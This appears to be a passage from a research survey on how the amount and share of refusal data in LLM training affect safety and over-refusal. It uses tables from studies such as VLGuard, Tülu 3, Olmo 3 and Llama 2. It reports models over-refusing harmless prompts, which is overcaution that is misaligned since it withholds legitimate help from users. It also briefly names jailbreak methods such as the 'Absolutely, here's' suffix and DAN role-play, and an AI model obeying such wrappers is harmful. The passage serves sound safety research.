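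The models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers did not know whether larger ones would need more safety examples. They trained no model on more than 2,000 safety examples. Their harmful prompts were plain requests, and they expected skilled attackers to still find ways around the training.

### The same refusals with less general data

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, reused Bianchi and colleagues' refusals with newer models and far less general data. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each general dataset had 1,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly (written by human annotators) or LIMA (a small curated set drawn largely from web forums and how-to guides). They added 100, 200 or 500 refusals to each dataset and trained for ten epochs with a memory-saving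 form of LoRA.

The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the published results. Each cell shows the refusal rate on harmful requests, averaged over four tests, followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Refusals added | Safety share | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27% / 7% | 17% / 7% | 31% / 8% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 83% / 21% | 85% / 14% | 67% / 10% |
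| 200 | 16.7% | 88% / 26% | 84% / 16% | 73% / 12% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 91% / 30% | 90% / 15% | 74% / 13% |

The first 100 refusals in the training data raised refusal of harmful requests by 36 to 68 percentage points, while another 400 added only five to eight points. This matches the shape of Bianchi and colleagues' curve, but with the effect measured in actual refusals.

The choice of general data strongly affected over-refusal. With 500 refusals in the training data, the models trained on Alpaca refused harmful requests about as often as those trained on Dolly, but they refused twice as many harmless ones. The cause is unclear. Bianchi and colleagues used only Alpaca in their dose experiment, so the over-refusal they found might have been milder with other general data.

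The smallest safety set here makes up 9.1% of the training data, the same share as the largest set in the earlier experiment, but it contains 100 examples instead of 2,000. The four models trained on Alpaca with 100 safety examples refused 19–24% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the older LLaMA model trained with 2,000 had trouble with more than half. Even at a 33% safety share, none of the newer models refused more than 34%. The safety share alone therefore does not determine over-refusal. The number of safety examples may be the reason, but the two studies also used different models, training settings and versions of XSTest.

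Results varied a good deal between individual runs. Mistral trained on Dolly refused 87% of harmful requests when the training mix included 100 refusals, 67% with 200 and 87% with 500. The drop at 200 is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason for 200 refusals to work worse than 100 or 500. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

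An and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much a model learns from responses alone, so they trained a second set of models on the same responses with every instruction removed, including the requests that had prompted refusals. With Alpaca responses and 500 refusals, Gemma 2 9B still refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 92% when it was trained with the requests too. Mistral's rate fell from 89% to 49% without the requests. A pretrained model must therefore already have some sense of which requests to refuse. That helps explain why so few examples are enough, since they mainly need to teach the model to act on that sense.

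### Larger doses

Two later studies used well over 2,000 safety examples, although both started from instruction-tuned models. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on safety datasets, using both the full sets and random samples of 2,400 examples. Two of the datasets are versions of TRIDENT, a synthetic collection of harmful requests with safe responses. Another, WildJailbreak, is much larger and includes tactics from real attempts to get around safety training, along with harmless requests that look harmful. The averages below cover six measures of unsafe responses and five over-refusal tests.

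| Safety data | Examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Using all of TRIDENT instead of a small sample hardly changed either outcome. Using all of WildJailbreak improved both, but it took over a hundred times as much data, and the model still gave more unsafe responses than any of the TRIDENT models. The contrast suggests that more safety data helps mainly when it includes kinds of requests that a small sample misses. It also shows that over-refusal does not have to rise with the number of safety examples if they include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Li and colleagues point out that Bianchi and colleagues'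 safety set had no such requests.

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the original dose experiment by mixing increasing amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples, but they started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model that was already fine-tuned. More safety data did not consistently make the model safer, and its average score on 11 general tests tended to fall as they added more. The flat benchmark scores in the 2023 experiment therefore may not hold with much more safety data, although the different starting model makes the two experiments hard to compare directly.

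Tan and colleagues found that the useful amount of safety data depends on the kind of request. For requests with malicious intent but no explicitly harmful content, safety improved quickly and then levelled off. For prompts that contain something harmful without malicious intent, safety kept rising with more data. They argue that handling this second kind depends on what the model knows. For example, a model has to know that acetomorphine is heroin and that acetaminophen is a common painkiller, and refusal examples are a poor way to teach such facts.

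### Joint training of a computer-use agent

Small amounts of refusal data can also have a large effect on agents, which act on a computer instead of only writing answers. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and key presses. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, not its pretrained version, so the experiment tests training new skills and safety together on top of an existing model and does not fully repeat instruction tuning.

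The training data consisted of 2,740 trajectories, or step-by-step records of a task:

- 2,199 recorded the successful completion of ordinary tasks.
- 460 recorded tasks with a hazard on the screen, such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake website, in which the agent avoided the hazard and finished the job.
- 81 recorded refusals, either because the user's goal was harmful or because there was no safe way to reach it.

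Refusals were thus 3% of the trajectories, close to the share in Bianchi and colleagues' abstract. They may have been a smaller share of the training examples, because each step of a trajectory was a separate example and an agent that refuses takes fewer steps.

Kang and colleagues then trained versions on different parts of the data, giving each the same number of training steps. They measured ability on OSWorld, a set of 361 ordinary computer tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks where an innocent-looking instruction can lead to harm. The avoidance rate is the percentage of OS-BLIND tasks in which the agent did not cause the harmful outcome.

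| Training data | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND avoidance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3.5-9B) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks + hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks + refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks + more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Leaving the 81 refusals out of the full mixture cut avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%, or from about 199 tasks to 39. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and a shorter run cannot explain it because the number of training steps was equal. The refusals taught the agent that it could stop at all. The 460 hazard trajectories, which taught it how to carry on safely, had a much smaller effect on avoidance.

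When the researchers replaced the hazard trajectories with more refusals, avoidance stayed about the same, but the agent completed roughly 23 fewer OSWorld tasks than with the full mixture. The agent may have been over-refusing, although the completion rate does not separate tasks it refused from tasks it tried and failed. The full mixture and the version with only ordinary tasks and refusals differed by just four or five tasks, which could easily be chance.

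The avoidance rate is similarly flawed because it counts deliberate refusals, safe ways of finishing the task and accidental failures all as successes, so an agent that did nothing would score 100%. The fully trained agent was not that passive, since it completed more ordinary OSWorld tasks than the original model. But it may still refuse harmless tasks that look risky, which OSWorld was not designed to test. Kang and colleagues also did not try adding the 81 refusals in a separate stage after the agent had learned its ordinary tasks, so the gain may come from the refusals themselves rather than from training on everything together.

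## The two methods compared on the same models

When both methods use the same safety data and enough ordinary data, they reduce compliance with harmful requests by about the same amount. Models trained by mixed retraining may refuse slightly fewer harmless requests, but this advantage is uncertain. The main evidence comes from Zong and colleagues, who trained five pairs of models to answer questions about images, using post-hoc fine-tuning for one model in each pair and mixed retraining for the other.

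### The data and the training runs

The safety set, VLGuard, has 2,000 training images from five existing collections, including Flickr photographs, hateful memes and clickbait advertisements. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images sorted them into harmful and harmless and wrote the instructions and responses. Each harmful image has one instruction, with a refusal that explains the problem. Each harmless image has one instruction with an ordinary answer and another, such as a request for personal details about people in the picture, with a refusal. The roughly 3,000 pairs therefore contain 2,000 refusals, one per image, and about 1,000 ordinary answers. A test set of 1,000 other images follows the same pattern.

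The post-hoc runs combined VLGuard with 5,000 of the model's original training examples, and the mixed runs combined it with all of them. MiniGPT-v2, another image-question model, had one epoch of post-hoc training, and LLaVA-1.5 had three. The researchers put the safety share of the mixed data at 0.3% for LLaVA and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2. The LLaVA figure is consistent with 2,000 refusals among about 665,000 general examples, and would be about 0.45% if it also counted VLGuard's ordinary answers.

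The comparison covers five pairs of models. Four are LLaVA, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, each size trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The fifth is MiniGPT-v2, trained only with LoRA.

### Results for the five pairs

Each cell below gives the post-hoc result first and the mixed result second. All figures are percentages of requests answered, so lower is better in every column except the last.

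| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | Harmful XSTest | Harmful request, safe image | Harmful image | Harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, full | 0.0 / 0.2 | 13.1 / 10.6 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 80.8 / 82.4 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA | 0.2 / 0.2 | 12.3 / 11.2 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 0.9 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 77.2 / 83.6 |
| LLaVA 13B, full | 0.2 / 0.0 | 6.2 / 8.5 | 2.0 / 0.5 | 1.3 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 77.2 / 84.0 |
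| LLaVA 13B, LoRA | 0.4 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 11.2 | 5.5 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 83.2 / 83.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.8 / 5.1 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 5.2 / 6.3 | 12.4 / 10.2 | 81.2 / 84.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced how often the models answered harmful requests like those in the safety data. The original models answered 56% to 88% of the harmful image requests. After safety training, every LLaVA model answered about 1% or fewer. MiniGPT-v2 improved less and still answered more than 10% of requests about harmful images with either method. On FigStep, a test that hides harmful instructions in an image as text, compliance fell from at least 90% to zero in nine of the ten models and to 2% in the tenth.

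The suffix in the second column is the instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's". Mixed retraining resisted it better in two pairs and worse in three, and the averages are nearly equal, at 9.2% and 9.3%. Neither method was clearly better against two stronger attacks on the 7B model either. When another language model kept rewriting the harmful request, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against the retrained model and 34% of the time against the post-hoc model. When the attack used the model's weights to craft a misleading image, 42% of the retrained model's outputs were toxic, compared with 38% of the post-hoc model's.

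Whether the retrained models were safer depends on how the researchers counted refusals. With keyword matching, which produced the figures in the table, the retrained models answered fewer harmful XSTest prompts in all five pairs. (The 0.1% in the table must be a misprint, because one answer out of 200 is 0.5%.) With Llama-Guard as the judge, the retrained model was safer in two pairs, less safe in two and equal in one. The average harmful-compliance rate was then 2.2% for post-hoc models and 2.6% for retrained ones.

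### How certain is the difference in over-refusal?

In every pair, the retrained model answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts. The gap averages 3.6 percentage points and ranges from 0.4 points (one of 250 prompts) to 6.8 points (17 prompts).

A model that answers 82% of 250 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{250}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is therefore about ±4.8 points for one model. For the difference between two models it would be about ±6.7 points if their refusals were unrelated, and only the largest of the five gaps exceeds that.

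In practice the margin should be narrower, because both models answered the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. For example, if two models gave different results on 50 of the 250 prompts, the margin on their difference would be about ±5.5 points. Of the five gaps, only those of 6.4 and 6.8 points would then be larger than chance would normally produce. The published totals don't show how often the paired models' results differed.

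Together, the five pairs are only slightly more persuasive than any one of them. If the methods were equally good, all five gaps would favor the same method one time in 16. Treating the gaps as five independent measurements gives a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 7.2 points. That interval is too narrow because four of the pairs are versions of LLaVA, and all five share one safety set and one set of test prompts. The researchers also trained each model only once, so a different random seed might have changed any of these results by several prompts. A small advantage for mixed retraining is plausible, but this experiment cannot establish it.

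Human ratings point slightly the other way. Three people compared answers from the safety-trained models with answers from the originals, without knowing which was which, on 30 items from each part of the VLGuard test set. On harmless requests, they preferred the post-hoc models' answers to the originals' 52–55% of the time and the retrained models' answers 42–50% of the time. The retrained model scored five to ten points lower in each of the three pairs. But with 30 items, the margin of error on a single preference rate can be as wide as ±18 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

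GPT-4 rated answers to all 558 harmless requests, and mixed retraining scored higher in all five pairs, by an average of less than one point. Both sets of ratings are consistent with the XSTest result, because they measure the quality of answers to ordinary image questions, whereas XSTest measures refusals of text that looks dangerous.

### Other differences between the runs

The post-hoc runs already included replay, so the experiment compares replaying a little of the original data with repeating all of it. Leaving out replay, as in the safety-only run, raised over-refusal far more than the choice between the two methods did.

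The runs also differed in length. Post-hoc fine-tuning of LLaVA was far shorter than mixed retraining, but it used each refusal example three times rather than once. The post-hoc models were therefore trained more on refusing and much less on answering. Either difference could account for a few extra false refusals, independently of the starting weights.

Mixed retraining started from unusual weights. LLaVA-1.5 was built from Vicuna, a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, and MiniGPT-v2 from Llama 2 Chat. Training to answer questions about images weakened this tendency to refuse. Vicuna 7B complied with 9.5% of harmful XSTest prompts, and LLaVA 7B with 26.5%. Because mixed retraining went back to the chat model, the 2,000 refusals mainly had to preserve the tendency, whereas post-hoc fine-tuning had to restore it.

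The two methods therefore moved the answer rate on harmless XSTest prompts in opposite directions. Vicuna 7B answered 74% of them. Ordinary image training raised that to 91.2%, and post-hoc safety training then lowered it to 80.8%. Mixed retraining raised it from 74% to 82.4%. The 13B model and MiniGPT-v2 showed the same pattern. Bianchi and colleagues, however, retrained from pretrained models that had not already learned to refuse, so a developer who does the same cannot assume that a 0.3% safety share would be enough.

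Keyword matching is another weakness, because it misses refusals phrased in unfamiliar words, but it probably did not create the over-refusal gap. The retrained models appeared to answer more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones. If mixed retraining had only made refusals less formulaic, the models would have appeared to answer more of both.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, found that keyword matching and Llama-Guard agreed on individual responses to harmful image requests about as often as they would by chance. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which can be close to zero even for two reliable methods if nearly all responses fall into one category. The finding is still a reason to distrust small differences in harmful compliance. Llama-Guard cannot serve as a second check on over-refusal, because it detects unsafe content, and answering a harmless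 prompt is as safe as refusing it.

XSTest also covers only text, and results on harmless image requests conflict. Guo and colleagues asked VLGuard-trained models to describe harmless images from VLGuard and found that the models had a strong tendency to refuse. But *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that VLGuard-trained LLaVA models complied with 98.9–100% of requests sampled from three ordinary image-instruction datasets. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. According to *Safety Mirage*, more than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions contain "what", so a command to describe a picture looks less like the examples the model learned to answer.

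### Later tests of the same methods

*Safety Mirage* reports results for both methods on the same four versions of LLaVA. Zong and colleagues trained at least one of these models, so the comparison is partly a new test of existing models. The paper also tests the models on image questions from SPA-VL, a safety dataset that neither method used for training. Each cell again gives the post-hoc result first and the mixed result second.

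| Model | Harmful SPA-VL requests answered | Harmless SPA-VL requests refused | Harmless VLGuard requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, full | 13.6% / 14.3% | 60.4% / 68.7% | 2.7% / 4.5% |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA | 20.4% / 21.5% | 62.3% / 59.3% | 3.4% / 3.1% |
| LLaVA 13B, full | 17.0% / 18.1% | 57.0% / 58.9% | 2.7% / 4.8% |
| LLaVA 13B, LoRA | 12.1% / 14.3% | 61.1% / 63.4% | 3.4% / 3.1% |

The advantage of mixed retraining does not appear on SPA-VL. The retrained models refused more of the harmless requests in three of the four pairs and complied with slightly more of the harmful ones in all four. Most of these differences are tiny. The percentages fit a test of 265 requests, which would make the gaps in harmful compliance two to six requests. More strikingly, both methods left LLaVA refusing about 60% of the harmless requests, up from 15–20% before safety training, so the low over-refusal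 on VLGuard's own test questions did not carry over to this dataset.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found a far larger difference between the methods. They trained Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna to read images using the LLaVA recipe. In one version they mixed VLGuard into the image-instruction data, and in the other they fine-tuned on VLGuard alone after the image training. For the text tests they used WildJailbreak and SorryBench, a broad set of unsafe requests.

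| Starting model | Safety training | Harmful text requests answered | Harmful image requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | None | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Mixed | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Post-hoc, VLGuard only | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Vicuna | None | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% |
| Vicuna | Mixed | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% |
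| Vicuna | Post-hoc, VLGuard only | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% |

Lee and colleagues' two safety-trained Llama models differ by 52 points in XSTest refusals. Because the post-hoc runs had no replay, this gap is mainly further evidence against fine-tuning on safety data alone.

Their text results are more informative because they show a weakness in mixed retraining that did not appear in Zong and colleagues' tests. The mixed Llama model refused nearly all harmful image requests but still complied with 44.8% of harmful text requests. The original LLaVA models refused most AdvBench requests before any safety training, so AdvBench could hardly have exposed this weakness. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests, the mixed Llama model complied with 48.6% of requests, compared with 58.1% for the version with no safety training.

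Lee and colleagues conclude that neither method is satisfactory and recommend averaging the weights of two models. They averaged the model fine-tuned on VLGuard with one that had received extra image-chat training, weighted four to six. For Vicuna, the combined model complied with about 1% of harmful requests and refused 31.1% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 92.8%. But it averaged 49.4 on image-question tests, well below the mixed model's 60.9.

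The best evidence on the effect of the starting weights comes from a text-only experiment in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). The researchers trained the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, on the same safety and general data. This removes the differences in data and in the share of safety data that complicate the VLGuard comparison. The experiment does not reproduce mixed retraining exactly, because the researchers chose their own general data instead of using the data behind the official instruction-tuned version.

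They tested harmful prompts in up to 60 languages, along with harmless ones that put different words into the same sentence patterns. The two rows for each of these tests come from separate sets of original prompts, HarmBench and WildGuardMix.

| Test | Pretrained, then trained on the mix | Instruction-tuned, unchanged | Instruction-tuned, then trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered (HarmBench) | 3.3% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
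| Harmful prompts answered (WildGuardMix) | 2.6% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Matched harmless prompts refused (HarmBench) | 13.5% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Matched harmless prompts refused (WildGuardMix) | 12.7% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| OR-Bench prompts refused | 15.0% | 82.6% | 27.4% |
| Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 45.2% | 63.3% | 50.3% |

The starting model made almost no difference to harmful compliance and little to refusal of the matched harmless prompts, but it did matter on OR-Bench. The official instruction-tuned model refused 82.6% of those prompts, and training it on the mix removed most but not all of that over-refusal. The pretrained model had not been trained to over-refuse in the first place. After a further round of DPO, the refusal rates of the two resulting models still differed by 11 points. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts are actually harmful, so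 some of these refusals were correct, but that applies to both models.

The finished model also kept more of its maths ability. A developer choosing between the two starting points would therefore need to consider what the finished model has already learned, including any habits worth removing. Unlike Apertus, which refused too much, the original LLaVA refused too little, and starting from it did not put post-hoc fine-tuning at a comparable disadvantage.

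### Number of refusals or share of the data?

The VLGuard experiment used the same 2,000 refusals in both methods, but they made up 25% of the post-hoc data and only 0.3% of the mixed data for LLaVA. Harmful compliance on image requests was nearly identical despite this 80-fold difference. This suggests that, for requests resembling the safety examples, the number of refusals matters much more than their share. The numbers are not perfectly matched, because the post-hoc LLaVA models were trained on each refusal three times.

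*SafeMERGE* (2025) allows a rough check of this. It reports fine-tuning finished chat models on either maths problems or a much larger set of medical questions, with 100 to 2,500 safety examples mixed in. At 2,500, the safety examples made up roughly a quarter of the maths mixture but only about 1% of the medical one. The harmfulness scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the DirectHarm test.

| Safety examples | Mixed with maths | Mixed with medical questions |
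|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| 500 | 14.4 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

These results can be predicted from the number of safety examples but not from their share of the mixture. The two columns are nearly the same, even though the safety shares differ by a factor of 20 or more. The 100 safety examples in the maths data and the 2,500 in the medical data are both slightly over 1% of their mixtures, yet the scores are 17.8 and 11.8.

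Llama 2 fits the pattern less well. With 100 safety examples, it scored 10.2 after maths training and 26.0 after medical training. With 2,500, the scores were 7.5 and 12.2. The share of safety examples in the training data may have mattered more for this model, or the medical data may have done more damage to its existing safety training.

Evidence from instruction tuning itself is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that pretrained models became much less safe when the instruction data had a lower ratio of safety examples, unless the models had already received safety training. A lower ratio usually also means fewer safety examples, so this doesn't show whether the ratio or the number of examples was responsible.

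Over-refusal depends more on the share of refusals in the training data, but mainly when that share is high. Refusals make up two thirds of VLGuard, and LLaVA 7B trained on VLGuard alone answered 41.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. Adding 5,000 general examples cut the share to 25% and raised the answer rate to 77–81%, depending on the training method. Retraining with about 660,000 more general examples cut the share to 0.3% but raised the answer rate only to 82–84%, so most of the gain came from the first 5,000. Over-refusal also fell as general data increased in the Manacá scan, which covered higher refusal shares.

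Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the share of refusals in the training data also affects how far refusal spreads beyond the training examples. When 2,000 refusals were part of a very large mixture, their models learned to refuse harmful image requests but hardly changed their behaviour on harmful text. Models trained on the same refusals without general data refused almost all harmful text, but also most harmless text that resembled it. A high share seems to extend refusal to both kinds of text, as the similarity formula for safety-only training would predict. The 25% mixture might be a useful compromise, but Zong and colleagues did not test it on WildJailbreak or SorryBench.

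The share of examples can also be misleading if the training objective gives them extra weight. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models to write code, then summarise German text, then answer science questions. For each task, they mixed 5,000 task examples with the same 500 safety examples, including 350 refusals. Refusals made up only 6% of the data, yet Mistral's over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose by an average of 53 percentage points, while harmful compliance fell by 51.

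Their loss function helps explain why such a small share of safety data had such a large effect. It averages the loss on the task examples and the loss on the safety examples separately, then adds the two averages. In a batch of 16 with one safety example, that example counts as much as the other 15 combined. The task data were also narrow, with few ordinary requests for advice or information that could counteract the refusals. A developer who copies a safety share from another project therefore also needs to copy the loss weighting and the kind of general data.

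## How developers mix safety data into full training runs

Developers who control all of their own training data usually put safety data into the main instruction mix and then add more during preference training or reinforcement learning. In the openly documented recipes below, safety examples make up between 4% and 12% of the instruction data. Few developers have published experiments that isolate the effect of safety examples, though Meta did so for Llama 2 in 2023.

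### Llama 2: more safety data, the same helpfulness data

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an experiment in which Meta's developers trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. With the full set, safety data made up 10% of the mixture. That share is close to the highest in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, but the number of safety examples is 50 times as large. Each run fine-tuned the pretrained model for two epochs with the supervised recipe, so the experiment is a form of mixed retraining, although the developers present it as a test of data for reinforcement learning.

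They scored the results with two reward models, one trained to predict how safe people would find a response and the other how helpful. The mean safety score rose substantially as they added safety data, and the least safe responses gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed flat, which they attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data.

Reward scores don't measure how often a model carries out harmful requests. A mean helpfulness score can also hide rare refusals, so the developers used a classifier to count false refusals. The false-refusal rate rose with the amount of safety data on both of their test sets. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, it was only about 0.05% with all the safety data included. It was much higher on 210 borderline prompts like those in XSTest, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

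### Llama 3: a different mix for each model size

For Llama 3, Meta's developers again combined all their helpfulness and safety data in supervised training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they judged each mix by its violation rate (how often the model's responses broke a safety policy) and its false-refusal rate on borderline prompts. Their tests had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

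The best mix depended on the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the 70-billion-parameter model, and it was harder to make safe without causing false refusals. The developers attribute this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, which fits the similarity formula for over-refusal. Their account of safety fine-tuning doesn't include the proportions they used, so other developers cannot copy the mixes.

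The developers also added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data, using a higher ratio of them in more difficult risk areas. They credit this balance with keeping false refusals to a minimum, but they don't describe a run without the borderline data. They say "extensive ablations" showed that the quality of safety data matters more than its quantity, but they give no figures.

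### Tülu 3 with and without its safety data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training data along with its models, so anyone can calculate how much of it is safety data. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 turned the pretrained Llama 3.1 models into chat models through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The instruction tuning data had 939,344 examples, of which 110,983 (11.8%) were safety data.

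The share of refusals was lower than that. Two of the three safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, contributed 50,000 examples each, and the safety prompts cover both harmful and harmless scenarios. The third, CoCoNot, has about 11,000. It includes requests that are not harmful but that a model still should not simply fulfil, such as questions that leave out necessary information.

Ai2 repeated the instruction tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model without any of the three datasets. The last row of the table is calculated from the published scores.

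| Test | Full mix | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Average of all 11 general tests | 57.1 | 56.5 |

The safety data raised the safety score by 18 points without visibly harming general ability. The general average was slightly higher with the full mix, but the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. When Ai2 trained the same model with five random seeds, the overall average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1.

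The safety score combines refusals of harmful prompts with compliance on the harmless prompts in two of the six tests. Ai2 gives only the combined figure for this ablation, so it's unclear whether the safety data increased over-refusal. The developers report that prompts like CoCoNot's harmless contrasts helped to prevent over-refusal, but give no numbers. Two of the six tests also come from the same projects as WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Ai2 removed overlapping prompts from the training data, but the model was still trained on very similar ones, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

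The other 88% of the mix can affect safety too. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces safety losses to particular training examples and tests SafeTulu, a filtered version of the Tülu data. On Qwen 3 1.7B, an attack that appends an optimised string to each harmful request succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on the unfiltered data and 37.0% after training on SafeTulu. Removing examples at random did not help (52.0%), so the smaller amount of data cannot explain the improvement. Scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval did not fall.

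### Olmo 3: similar safety data in a larger mix

Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own pretrained models, first in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and then, with many changes, in *Olmo 3* (2025). The two main versions of Olmo 3 are Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Instruct's training starts from the Think model as it was just after instruction tuning, so Instruct goes through two rounds of instruction tuning that include safety data.

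The shares below are calculated from the published counts. The Think row for instruction tuning covers the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter version has nearly the same share.

| Model and stage | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, instruction tuning | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, instruction tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
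| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, instruction tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

Olmo 3 Instruct has nearly the same number of safety examples as Tülu 3, drawn from the same three datasets, but its instruction mix is more than twice as large, so the safety share fell by more than half. The reinforcement learning data for both versions of Olmo 3 covers maths, programming, precise instructions and general chat, but has no safety category.

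The next table gives the combined safety score after each stage. Scores for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are only roughly comparable because Ai2 changed its evaluation settings between the two.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
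| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

After instruction tuning, Olmo 3 Instruct scored only a few points below Tülu 3, even though safety data made up a much smaller share of its training mix. This agrees with the evidence from VLGuard and *SafeMERGE* that the number of safety examples matters more than their share. The support is weak, though, because the two recipes start from different pretrained models and Olmo 3 Instruct had already been trained on the Think safety data.

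The Think models scored more than 20 points lower than the Instruct models, although most of their safety prompts came from the same sources. The safety shares, 4.0% and 5.1%, are too close to plausibly explain the gap, but the responses may explain it. Ai2 had DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, write the Think responses to safety prompts. For DPO, it took the preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B, which scored only 69.0 on the same safety tests. Writing out long reasoning might also make a model more willing to comply, and Ai2 did not separate these possible causes.

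A longer reinforcement learning run, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, raised the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6. The cause is unclear because the run repeated the same data, which has no safety category.

Ai2 tested adding safety data to small versions of both instruction mixes. It took 100,000 general examples, added as many as 100,000 from one category, and trained an OLMo 2 model on the result. With safety data, the average score on general tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9 for the Think mix and fell from 29.0 to 27.0 for the Instruct mix. Most of the fall came from programming and precise instruction following. The published results for these runs include neither a safety score nor an over-refusal score, so they show that safety data may lower general performance but not whether it makes the model safer. Unlike *Tulu 3*, *Olmo 3* reports no run that removes the safety data from the final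 mix.

### Why developers return to safety after the main mix

One reason is that later stages can undo some of the safety gains from the main mix. Tülu 3 8B lost almost eight points of its safety score between instruction tuning and release, mostly on deliberate attacks. Its refusal rate fell from 88.3% to 62.0% on Do Anything Now, which wraps harmful requests in role-play instructions, but only from 98.4% to 94.7% on HarmBench, which uses plainer requests.

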